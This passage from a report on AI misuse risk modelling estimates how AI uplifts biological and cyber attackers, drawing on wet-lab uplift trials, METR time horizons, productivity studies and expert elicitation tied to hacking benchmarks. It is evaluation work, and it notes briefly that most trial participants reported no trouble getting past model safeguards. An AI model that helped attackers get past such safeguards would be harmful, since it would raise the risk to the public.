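The pooled estimate is probably the better choice because it uses far more of the data, but it assumes that AI's effects on the five tasks are related. Whichever row the modeller uses, the model should include the interval as well as the central figure. The central figure is enough to calculate average harm, but someone deciding whether safeguards are adequate also needs to know that harm could plausibly more than double.

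The upper end also depends on whether the effect carries over as a multiple of the success rate or as added percentage points. If AI adds percentage points, the registered result allows an increase of at most 6.9 points. The success rate is then 0.169 and the expected harm is $33.8 million, compared with $52.4 million if AI multiplies the rate.

Applying the ratio for a typical task, 1.42, to each of the three core tasks would multiply success at the whole sequence by 1.42³, or about 2.9, which is above the top of the pooled interval for that sequence. Expected harm would then be $57 million. The ratio also can't apply to every task in the trial, because it would raise success at micropipetting from 78 to 110 percent.

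Each task's success rate is a share of everyone enrolled, not only of those who passed the earlier tasks. Multiplying the control group's three core rates (0.55 × 0.18 × 0.12) gives about 1.2 percent, but 6.6 percent of the group completed all three tasks. People who succeeded at one task were more likely to succeed at the others, and nobody could attempt virus production without first succeeding at cell culture. The published rates imply the following chain.

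| Step | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 42 of 76 | 53 of 77 | 1.25 |
| Virus production, among those who passed cell culture | 9 of 42 | 14 of 53 | 1.23 |
| Molecular cloning, among those who passed both | 5 of 9 | 4 of 14 | 0.51 |
| All three | 5 of 76 | 4 of 77 | 0.79 |

These ratios multiply to 0.79, but only the first row and the total compare randomized groups. The 0.51 could reflect weaker novices who passed cell culture only with AI's help, bad advice from the AI models, or luck, since it involves only 23 people. If the risk model contains the whole sequence, entering the ratio for the sequence once is safer than building it up from the tasks.

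### A much larger effect on computer-based tasks

Zhang and colleagues, mostly from the AI company Scale AI and from SecureBio, found a far larger effect with models of about the same age. They gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. Ten people without a science background answered questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, with science backgrounds and programming experience, did the longer and more technical tasks and were randomly assigned to work with or without AI. Only this second part was strictly a randomized trial.

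Across all the tasks, AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4, from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. If a modeller multiplied a success rate of 0.25 by 4.16, the result would be a probability above 1. Multiplying the odds gives a probability of 0.58.

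| Task set | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5% | 28% | 22% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10% | 41% | 31% |
| DNA fragment design | 17% | 78% | no figure |
| Long-Form Virology | 58% | 53% | no figure |

Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four sets that had an expert comparison, but they often did worse than the models alone, as on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test. More than four in five tried to check the models' answers, and about half were unsure what to make of different models' answers. Novices who relied more on the models tended to score higher. Such reliance helps on a test where the models outperform the user, but in a laboratory it could set the user back when the model is wrong.

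The study also has a little evidence about safeguards. About 90 percent of participants with AI mentioned no difficulty getting past them. This suggests that these safeguards stopped few people, though not mentioning a difficulty is weaker evidence than reporting success.

The results of the two trials can both be correct because the trials measured different things. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests from these results that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. Participants in the second trial only had to give a correct answer, while those in the first also had to do the physical work. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because much of what they needed to learn was easier to show than to describe.

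The control groups also had very different baselines. Benchmark designers choose questions that are hard to answer by searching, so people without AI do badly and AI has plenty of room to help. In the laboratory, the control group had eight weeks to find established methods online. Suppose 80 percent of novices find a workable method by searching and 20 percent of those can carry it out, so 16 percent succeed overall. If AI raises the share who find a method to 95 percent and the share of those who can carry it out stays the same, overall success rises only to 19 percent. The same AI could still more than triple scores on the hard benchmark questions.

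One result from the study by Zhang and colleagues supports this explanation. In Long-Form Virology, the researchers gave participants the key scientific paper, and the group with AI did no better than the group without it. But the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions, and models refused some requests, so this result is only weak evidence.

A modeller can therefore use the computer-based results for steps that end in a correct design or analysis, and the laboratory results for steps that end in a physical product. A modeller who applied the larger effect to an entire biological attack would be assuming that every step is like answering a question.

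### The Los Alamos study and the case against statistical power

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a much smaller study. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with wet-lab experience, tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein over three days. Five had only the internet, and five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. One person without AI and three with it finished on the first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals rose to three without AI and four with it, though laboratory tests confirmed the protein for only two without AI and three with it.

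If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a first-attempt result at least this favourable to AI about 26 percent of the time. With groups of five, only a gap of four or more people would be statistically significant. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so the final totals don't show what people could do alone.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical power, because people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and success is too hard to measure, for a formal test to mean much. Regulators also don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. It would be more useful to record in detail what mistakes people make, where they make them and how the AI contributes. In an early version of the study, for example, a model kept telling people to press a red button on equipment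 that had none. Unlike a success rate, a record of such errors could help developers decide which kinds of advice to restrict.

The argument supports close observation, but it doesn't count against larger trials. Differences between people are a reason to enrol more of them, because with five in each group, one unusually capable person can change the result. Observers can see that an AI model gave bad advice, but they need a comparison group to know whether people without the model would have made as many mistakes. A risk model needs the size of an effect and its uncertainty, which a trial can estimate even if the result isn't statistically significant.

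Hong and colleagues show that a trial can do both, since they recorded searches, conversations with the models and progress through each step. Their experience also supports part of the Los Alamos argument, because even with 153 people the main result was too imprecise to settle much, and the records of partial progress were among the more informative findings. A trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent. Tasks that more novices can finish would require fewer people, but they would be less like the difficult steps in the risk model.

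The Los Alamos study's own rule for sample size is that the AI group should have about as many people as one divided by the probability that an attacker gives up after a failure. If that probability is 1 percent, the group needs about 100 people, enough to have a chance of seeing a success that occurs in 1 percent of attempts. But a group of 100 would miss such a success 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The rule also treats 100 people trying once each as equivalent to one person trying 100 times, although one person can learn from failure or repeat the same mistake.

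It also proposes letting every participant attempt each segment of the work, even after failing the previous one. This gives much more data on the later segments, but a risk model needs the success rate on each segment among people who passed the earlier ones, so researchers should also report results for that group separately.

### From participants to attackers

Even a precise trial result may not hold for attackers. The table gives the likely direction of each difference between attackers and the participants in the laboratory trial. A higher success rate without AI doesn't imply a larger gain from AI, so the two have separate columns.

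| How attackers may differ | Success without AI | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger motivation | Probably higher | Could go either way |
| More time | Higher | Smaller on easy tasks, perhaps larger on hard ones |
| Working as a team | Higher | Smaller if a member already has the knowledge |
| More skill at using AI | About the same | Larger |
| No equipment or materials supplied | Lower | Could go either way |
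| Newer models | About the same | Probably larger |

Participants received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study, but an attacker may care far more about succeeding. Results from participants who attended nearly every session roughly indicate how persistence affects success. Among those without AI, 63 percent succeeded at cell culture, compared with 55 percent of the whole control group. The risk ratio hardly changed, at 1.28 instead of 1.25. But attackers also have to work in secret, and fear of discovery could make them stop early or avoid asking for help.

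An attacker with a year to spare could gain either more or less from AI than the trial's participants did. The gain could be smaller because extra time can reduce a difference in success rates to a difference in speed. In the warm-up task, about four in five people succeeded in both groups, but the typical participant with AI needed two days instead of three. Cell culture might have shown the same pattern if the trial had lasted six months. The gain could be larger on the harder tasks, where AI had helped people get further by the end, and some of them might have finished with more time.

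Participants in both laboratory studies worked separately, and Hong and colleagues also blocked email and messaging. A team can divide the work and catch mistakes, which should raise its success rate with or without AI. If one member is a trained biologist, the team has fewer gaps in knowledge for AI to fill, but that member can also ask AI better questions and recognise wrong answers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices do. Hong and colleagues found no sign that people with more experience gained more, but nearly all of their participants were beginners, so the trial provides little evidence about trained users.

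Skill at using AI probably matters, though the laboratory trial provides little direct evidence on this. People who used the models more weren't significantly more successful at cell culture, but the interval was wide enough to allow for heavy users having much better odds. The computer-based tasks give a better reason to think that skilled users would gain more, because the models alone outperformed the novices who used them. Some of those novices had experience testing AI, so ordinary users might get even less out of the models.

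The laboratory trial gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, so they did not have to buy materials or set up. It also presented the tasks separately, so participants did not have to combine them into one project. A modeller needs separate parameters for these missing steps, and the trial provides no evidence about how much AI helps with them. If AI is good at planning purchases and finding substitutes, the trial understates the total uplift. If lack of equipment stops most attackers, better laboratory skills would make little difference to them.

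The most obvious difference is the age of the models. GPT-5 became available to participants only six weeks into the eight-week study, so the results mostly describe even older models. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results to estimate the worst-case risk from leading models. Newer models might make the biggest difference in cloning, where wrong recommendations held people back. Of the 14 people with AI who passed the other two core tasks, four also passed cloning. If they had passed cloning at the same rate as the nine people in the control group who passed the other two tasks, about eight would have finished the core sequence, and its risk ratio would have been about 1.6 instead of 0.79.

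No public wet-lab trial appears to have used models from 2026. The closest evidence is Anthropic's virology protocol test with Claude Mythos Preview, but nobody carried out the protocols. RAND's two hacking studies show how quickly newer models can make a trial's results out of date. Laboratory work may change more slowly because someone still has to do it by hand. Until a new trial appears, a modeller can start from the 2025 interval and show how the risk estimate changes with larger effects, but shouldn't treat the interval's upper end as a limit for current models.

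## Estimating time and cost savings

In the wet-lab trial, novices with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner than those without it, but the risk equation has no term for days saved. A modeller has to convert the saved time into more attempts per year, or into a better chance that an attempt finishes before the actor gives up or someone stops it.

### More attempts per year

Suppose an attempt takes 12 weeks, three of which are spent on a task that AI makes twice as fast. The attempt now takes 10.5 weeks, so a group that spends the same total time on attacks each year can make 14 percent more attempts (12 ÷ 10.5 ≈ 1.14). In the running example, this raises expected harm from $20 million to $22.9 million a year. A modeller who doubled the number of attempts because the task is twice as fast would get $40 million.

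If the task takes up a share *f* of the attempt's time and AI makes the task *s* times as fast, the attempt rate rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*), which is Amdahl's law.

| Share of the attempt spent on the task | Task twice as fast | Task ten times as fast | Task takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +5% | +10% | +11% |
| 25% | +14% | +29% | +33% |
| 50% | +33% | +82% | +100% |
| 90% | +82% | +426% | +900% |

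A test of the AI model can help with *s*, but *f* has to come from evidence about how attackers spend their time.

Even the 14 percent estimate holds only if working time limits the groups. Two 12-week attempts fill only 24 weeks of the year, so something else may be limiting them, such as a need to lie low after each attack. The saving also disappears if the faster task runs alongside a slower one. For example, writing malware faster doesn't shorten an attack if the group already writes it during a three-week wait for a victim to open an email.

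### Finishing before the actor gives up

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, model the other effect of saved time. They treat an attempt's chance of success as a function of the time invested, and average it over how long actors persist:

expected annual harm = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the total number of attempts per year by all actors, and *D* is the harm per success. *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for an actor who invests time *t*, and *f*(*t*) is the probability density of persisting that long (a different *f* from the share above). The integral replaces the product of step probabilities in the risk equation. The uplift is the harm calculated using the success curve with AI minus the harm calculated using the curve without it.

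Suppose an attempt in the running example can succeed only after the group finishes all 12 weeks of work, and a completed attempt succeeds 25 percent of the time. Suppose also that AI cuts the work to 10.5 weeks.

| How long the group persists | Share of attempts | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 weeks | 30% | 0% | 25% |
| 24 weeks | 20% | 25% | 25% |
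| Average | | 5% | 12.5% |

Expected harm rises from $20 million to $50 million because many groups were giving up shortly before they would have finished. If those groups had lasted 10 weeks instead of 11, the same AI would not have raised expected harm. Clymer and colleagues get the persistence figures from specialists, since no capability test measures them, and call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

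They also hold the number of attempts fixed. A modeller who wants to include both effects can't simply multiply them, because AI doesn't shorten attempts that groups abandon early. Suppose that each week 10 percent of the groups still working give up and start again on a new target. The chance of lasting 10.5 weeks is 33 percent, compared with 28 percent for 12 weeks, so success per attempt rises by 17 percent. Combining this with the earlier 14 percent increase by multiplication would give a 34 percent rise in harm. But most attempts end early, so the average attempt shrinks only from 6.8 to 6.4 weeks. The attempt rate therefore rises by 7 percent, and harm rises by 26 percent.

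Clymer and colleagues also assume that AI affects risk only through the time an attempt requires, so a modeller has to account separately for any change in the number of actors or the harm per successful attempt.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

Time horizons are expressed in hours, but they measure the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage, not the time it saves. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which METR predicts that a model succeeds half the time. The model's own running time is usually several times shorter than the expert's.

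Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a person anywhere from a second to 30 hours. They paid skilled professionals to do most of the tasks against the clock, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For 21 tasks they had no such times and relied on researchers' estimates. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to the results:

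chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

In this formula, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50 percent horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the chance of success to 80 percent gives an 80 percent horizon of *h* ÷ 4^(1/β), which is far below the 50 percent horizon when β is small. Kwa and colleagues found 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than the 50 percent horizons.

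The gap has since widened for at least one model. In a March review of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50 percent horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, and its other figures imply an 80 percent horizon of just over one hour. These horizons correspond to a β of about 0.6, which predicts success on 82 percent of one-hour tasks, 66 percent of four-hour tasks and 40 percent of 24-hour tasks.

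Some gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons is unavoidable. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) raises the possibility that success rates decay exponentially with task length. If so, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours would have an 80 percent horizon of 3.9 hours. The curve for Opus 4.6 is much shallower than that, probably in part because tasks of equal length aren't equally hard for a model. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

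The fitting method also affects the horizon estimates. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the formula can fit those failures only by flattening the whole curve. When METR counted every Opus 4.6 run on tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the 80 percent horizon nearly doubled, but the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the model's record had improved. A modeller should not treat the 80 percent figure as an independent measurement of reliability.

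### How far to trust the hours

Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent. Excluding METR's public tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of a handful of machine-learning tasks. The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The lengths of the longest tasks are therefore likely to be overestimated, which would inflate the highest horizons.

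METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these. Its central estimate for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where the work required judgement. METR's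 staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

Growth in the horizon is also hard to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The data do not support assuming that each doubling of the horizon shortens an attack by the same percentage.

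### Why a 12-hour horizon does not save 12 hours

Suppose a user would need 12 hours to do a task alone. If they give it to a model with a 12-hour horizon, they spend one hour writing instructions and two hours checking the result. Half the time the result is unusable, and the user then does the 12 hours of work themselves. The user spends an average of 3 + 0.5 × 12 = 9 hours, so the model saves three hours on average.

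A user who knows the work well may save nothing. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues in METR's own software as the people who maintained it. METR's task lengths are closer to the contractors' times, since the people it pays come to each task with little background. A 12-hour task might take an insider 2.4 hours. With the same three hours of instructing and checking, plus a 50 percent chance of having to do the job anyway, using the model would take the insider 4.2 hours on average, which is longer than doing the task without it.

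Attackers inside an unfamiliar network are more like the contractors, so the human times may be a reasonable guide for them. But they still have to instruct the model and check its work. In a note on common misreadings, METR (2026) says that estimating a speed-up from a time horizon requires measuring how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and doing parts of the work by hand, and suggests using screen recordings to measure this. It adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation, because the remaining failures will probably take more labour to fix.

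The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. In a November 2026 commentary, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that OpenAI's internal figures for real research work show its 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Naam had no comparable data from Anthropic, so this may not hold across the industry, but it is a reason to be careful about applying benchmark hours to messier work.

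Even a full 12-hour saving makes little difference to a long attempt. An attempt lasting twelve weeks at 40 hours a week takes 480 hours, so saving 12 of them raises the attempt rate by 2.6 percent. A modeller can use the horizon to identify which tasks in an attack a model might take over, but must also know how many such tasks there are and how much labour remains in each.

### Timing people at work

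The most direct evidence on time comes from trials that randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI. METR ran one in which 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks from their own projects, with early-2025 AI tools allowed on some of them. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The developers believed AI had made them 20 percent faster, as Dubach (2026) recounts, so their reports were wrong even about the direction of the effect.

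That result is now out of date because the tools have improved a great deal since. METR began a second study in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for the ten developers who had returned from the first study (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and 4 percent less for the new recruits (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). An 18 percent cut in time would mean 22 percent more tasks in the same hours, since 1 ÷ 0.82 = 1.22.

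METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those taking part said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken. A lower pay rate, $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have discouraged people from joining. The trial was therefore missing the people and tasks for which AI probably saves the most time, and a modeller concerned with attackers who rely heavily on AI would want data on them.

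Surveys are cheaper and don't require persuading people to work without AI, but they depend on people knowing how much time they have saved. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. When asked how much more *value* they produced, the same workers gave median answers of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

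METR had expected this kind of gap, because people use AI for tasks they would have skipped if AI hadn't made them quick. A researcher may build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week without getting any closer to a result. For an attack, the relevant saving is on work that the attempt would require even without AI.

Even the value estimates may be inflated. METR examined seven people who had claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could see the public output of two, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave lower estimates than any other group, though they may have overcorrected.

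Estimates from inside a leading developer are higher still. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* covers METR's November 2026 investigation, in which Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. Over the preceding year, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). These figures measure different things, so both could be right. A person can write code 12 times as fast while the whole project speeds up much less, because experiments still have to run and people still have to decide what to try next.

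The same limit applies to ordinary software. Dubach puts writing code at 25 to 35 percent of software development work, so by the earlier formula, doubling coding speed raises a team's finished output by only 14 to 21 percent. If the team writes more code than it can review and test, the amount of code may rise far more than the number of releases. For the same reason, lines of malware written would be a poor measure of attacks completed.

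### The cost of the most expensive steps

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind start by asking where attackers spend their resources. They argue that the main danger of AI in cybersecurity is a collapse in the cost of attack steps that used to take a lot of time, money or skill. They propose tracking the cost of a basket of typical attacks, much as statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods.

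They analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven representative types of attack for the basket. They then looked for the bottlenecks in each type, using detailed timelines of past breaches and specialists' estimates of the relative cost of each phase. Murray and colleagues report that a step counts as a bottleneck if it takes at least 10 percent of the attack's total resources. Evaluators then test how much AI cuts the cost of those steps. Their measures include time to completion compared with a person using ordinary tools, success rate, the expertise still required, and how easily the AI can repeat the task on further targets.

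Here is an invented attack that costs $100,000, in which AI halves the cost of the largest step.

| Step | Cost without AI | Cost with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Writing the malware | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Spreading through the network | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Reconnaissance | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Collecting payment | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| Total | $100,000 | $80,000 |

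A group limited by money can now afford 25 percent more attacks. If AI had instead made reconnaissance free, the group could afford only 9 percent more, however well the AI did on the test. The list of bottlenecks also changes as costs fall. Reconnaissance was below the cut-off at 8 percent of the original total, but it is 10 percent of the new $80,000 total, so evaluators who skipped it now need a test for it.

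Murray and colleagues prefer to estimate probabilities, because a cost figure has to combine time, money and knowledge in one unit, and there is no agreed rate for converting a month of expert work into dollars for a criminal group. But they accept that cost may give a simpler notion of uplift, and regard the two approaches as complementary. Cost is probably the better choice for estimating the attempt rate, which depends on how many attacks a group can afford.

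Using both approaches risks double counting, since Rodriguez and colleagues include the success rate among their measures of cost. If AI raises the success rate of the middle step in the running example from 0.25 to 0.35, each success at that step takes fewer tries and costs 29 percent less. A modeller who enters 0.35 as the step's probability and also raises the attempt rate to reflect the 29 percent saving has counted one improvement twice.

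The calculation needs several figures, and capability tests supply only some of them.

| Figure needed | Where it can come from | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Each step's share of time or cost | Timelines of past attacks, specialists' estimates | Attacks that nobody detected |
| Human time for the step without AI | Timed human attempts, control group of an uplift trial | Attackers' own skill and familiarity |
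| The AI system's running time and cost | Agentic task | Human labour for instructing and checking |
| Time saved by a person using AI | Uplift trial that records hours | Whether attackers use AI as participants did |
| How long actors persist | Case histories, specialists' estimates | No capability test measures it |

Even in an agentic test, the number of challenges solved isn't enough to estimate cost savings. Rodriguez and colleagues found that an early version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, now long out of date, solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges. To estimate savings, an evaluator also needs to know how much time and money a person would have spent on those 11, and how much an attacker would lose on the other 39 before giving up on the AI.

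An uplift trial can measure the saving directly if its organisers record times for everyone, including people who never finish. Comparing only the finishers can be misleading. Suppose 10 of the 100 people in the control group finish a task, taking 20 hours on average, and 30 of the 100 people with AI finish it, taking 25 hours on average. This comparison makes AI appear to slow people down, but the extra 20 finishers may be slower workers who would have failed without it. Plotting the share of each whole group that has succeeded by each hour avoids this problem and also gives an estimate of the curve *p*(*t*) for people like the participants.

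## Converting benchmark scores into parameter values

A risk modeller often has a benchmark score for a new AI model but no test of the parameter itself. There are two ways to estimate the parameter from the score. In expert elicitation, specialists estimate what value the parameter would take if attackers had a model with that score. In calibration, researchers run uplift trials with several models, see how the results vary with the models' scores, and use that relationship to predict the uplift from models that haven't been in a trial. SaferAI has done detailed work on elicitation for cyber attacks, while calibration is still mostly a proposal.

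### SaferAI's pilot

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried elicitation on a single parameter. They asked experts for the probability that a hypothetical cybercrime group, after using targeted phishing emails to get into a large company, succeeds in creating its malware with an AI model's help. The experts answered five times, each time assuming that a particular Cybench task was the hardest one the model could solve.

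The experts also had to assume that the group could use all of the model's abilities, so their answers leave out the effect of safeguards. They started from a baseline of 25 percent, which professional forecasters had estimated in another study.

The experts worked in two groups during a two-hour workshop. For each task, they had seven and a half minutes to read a description and write down an estimate, five to discuss it, and two and a half to revise it. Of the 20 people invited, 11 accepted and seven answered every question. Murray and colleagues then excluded two people who had misread the question, as later conversations confirmed.

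The table gives average final estimates, calculated from the published answers. The first two rows include seven people, and the other rows include only five (three in group A and two in group B).

| Hardest task the model can solve | Time of fastest human team | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing a malicious script | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| Exploiting a memory flaw in a program | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
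| Getting round limits on what a user can enter | 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| Escaping a restricted Python environment | 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| Getting past a web application's firewall | 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues fitted a curve to the answers and used it to estimate the probability of success for models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1. Those models reliably solved most tasks that had taken the fastest human team up to about half an hour, which puts them between the first two rows. The estimated probability was 30 to 35 percent for those models and 40 to 65 percent for a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

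The middle step of the running example has the same baseline of 25 percent. If that step represents creating malware and nothing else changes, raising it to 30 to 35 percent increases expected harm from $20 million a year to between $24 million and $28 million. The range of 40 to 65 percent gives $32 million to $52 million a year.

None of the five final answers for the hardest task falls inside the second range. Everyone in group A said 70 or 75 percent, and both people in group B said 38 percent. Group A thought that many crime groups have limited technical skills and would gain a lot from such a model. Group B thought that the tasks were isolated puzzles, whereas real malware development involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. In the running example, group A's average implies $57 million a year and group B's implies $30 million. A modeller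 would do better to report both figures than a range between them.

The five answers are also not fully independent, because the members of each group heard each other's arguments before giving their final estimates. With so few people, each answer has a large effect on the average. Two more answers of 38 percent would have lowered the overall average for the hardest task from 58 to 52 percent, and two more of 70 percent would have raised it to 62 percent.

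Some of the disagreement came from ambiguity in the question. The experts asked how well defended the company was, how long the group had, and whether the model could solve the task every time or only once. The headings in the worked claim are meant to specify details like these. Some participants also felt that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty pushed them to raise their estimate with each task.

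### Nine attack scenarios

Murray and colleagues later applied elicitation to whole attacks, in the nine cyber scenarios already mentioned. These range from an amateur diverting invoice payments to a leading state's hackers conducting espionage.

Murray and colleagues reviewed 24 cybersecurity benchmarks, looking for one that current models were far from mastering, that other researchers trusted, and that had realistic tasks, consistent scoring and a clear order of difficulty. Most did not meet these criteria because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on an AI model as the grader. They chose Cybench for parameters that involve cryptography or inventive use of tools, and BountyBench for those that involve exploiting flaws or dealing with live systems. Because BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, they had an AI model rank its tasks in four ways, combined the rankings,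 and asked a specialist to check part of the result.

The hardest task a model can solve is a poor description of what real models can do. Murray and colleagues take it to mean that the model solves that task and all easier ones more than nine times in ten, and usually fails at anything harder. The best BountyBench result they knew of came from OpenAI's o3, which had found the flaws in five of 47 tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st counting from the easiest. They added these ranks to get 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including the 15th would exceed 113, so they treated o3 as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, plus three much harder ones, so the experts were estimating the effect of a model quite unlike o3.

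Asking experts about only a few tasks also reduces accuracy. Murray and colleagues judged that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve Cybench tasks that take humans up to about 45 minutes. The human experts had given estimates for an 11-minute task and for a considerably harder one that takes more than 45 minutes, but for nothing in between. The risk model therefore used their estimates for the 11-minute task, which probably made the estimated uplift too small.

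### The Delphi rounds

The elicitation used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, compare their reasons, and then estimate again, without having to agree at the end. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They made estimates for only one of the nine scenarios, in which a crime group of about ten people attacks small and medium-sized companies with ransomware.

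That scenario has ten parameters to estimate, each at five levels of AI ability, so every expert had to answer 50 questions per round. Each answer consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between those two values. Between rounds, the experts discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by people with strong forecasting records.

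For each step of the attack, the experts estimated

*P*(*sᵢ* | *sᵢ₋₁*, *B*)

where *sᵢ* is success at the step, *sᵢ₋₁* is success at the step before it, and *B* is the hardest benchmark task the model can solve. It is enough to condition on the step immediately before, because an attacker who has passed that one must also have passed all the earlier ones. The number of actors, the attempt rate and the harm per attack also depend on *B*, so one score can change every parameter in the risk equation.

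### From estimates to a distribution of harm

Murray and colleagues combine the experts' answers by Monte Carlo simulation. They first turn each expert's ranges into probability distributions. The simulation then picks an expert at random, draws a value for every parameter from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values to get an annual harm. Repeating this many times gives an estimate of how likely different levels of harm are, given what the experts believe.

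Taking all the values in one draw from the same expert keeps related opinions together. Suppose one expert thinks AI changes nothing in the running example, for a harm of $20 million. Another thinks it doubles both the number of groups and the success rate of the middle step, for a harm of $80 million. The average is $50 million. If the computer instead chose an expert at random separately for each value, the average would be $45 million, and half of the draws would give $40 million, a figure neither expert believes.

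The shape of each distribution also affects the average. For quantities such as the number of actors, Murray and colleagues use a curve whose mean is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) ÷ 6, where *a* and *b* are its lower and upper ends and *m* is the best guess. If the best guess is 100 groups and the curve runs from 40 to 400, the mean is 140 groups. Expected harm is then $28 million, compared with $20 million using the best guess alone. An expert's estimate of the highest plausible number can therefore matter as much as the best guess.

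### Where the experts disagreed

The nine experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of actors or the harm per attack, than about the probability of success at a step. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. Murray and colleagues point out that this could be partly because a probability can't exceed 1, but the number of attackers has no such limit.

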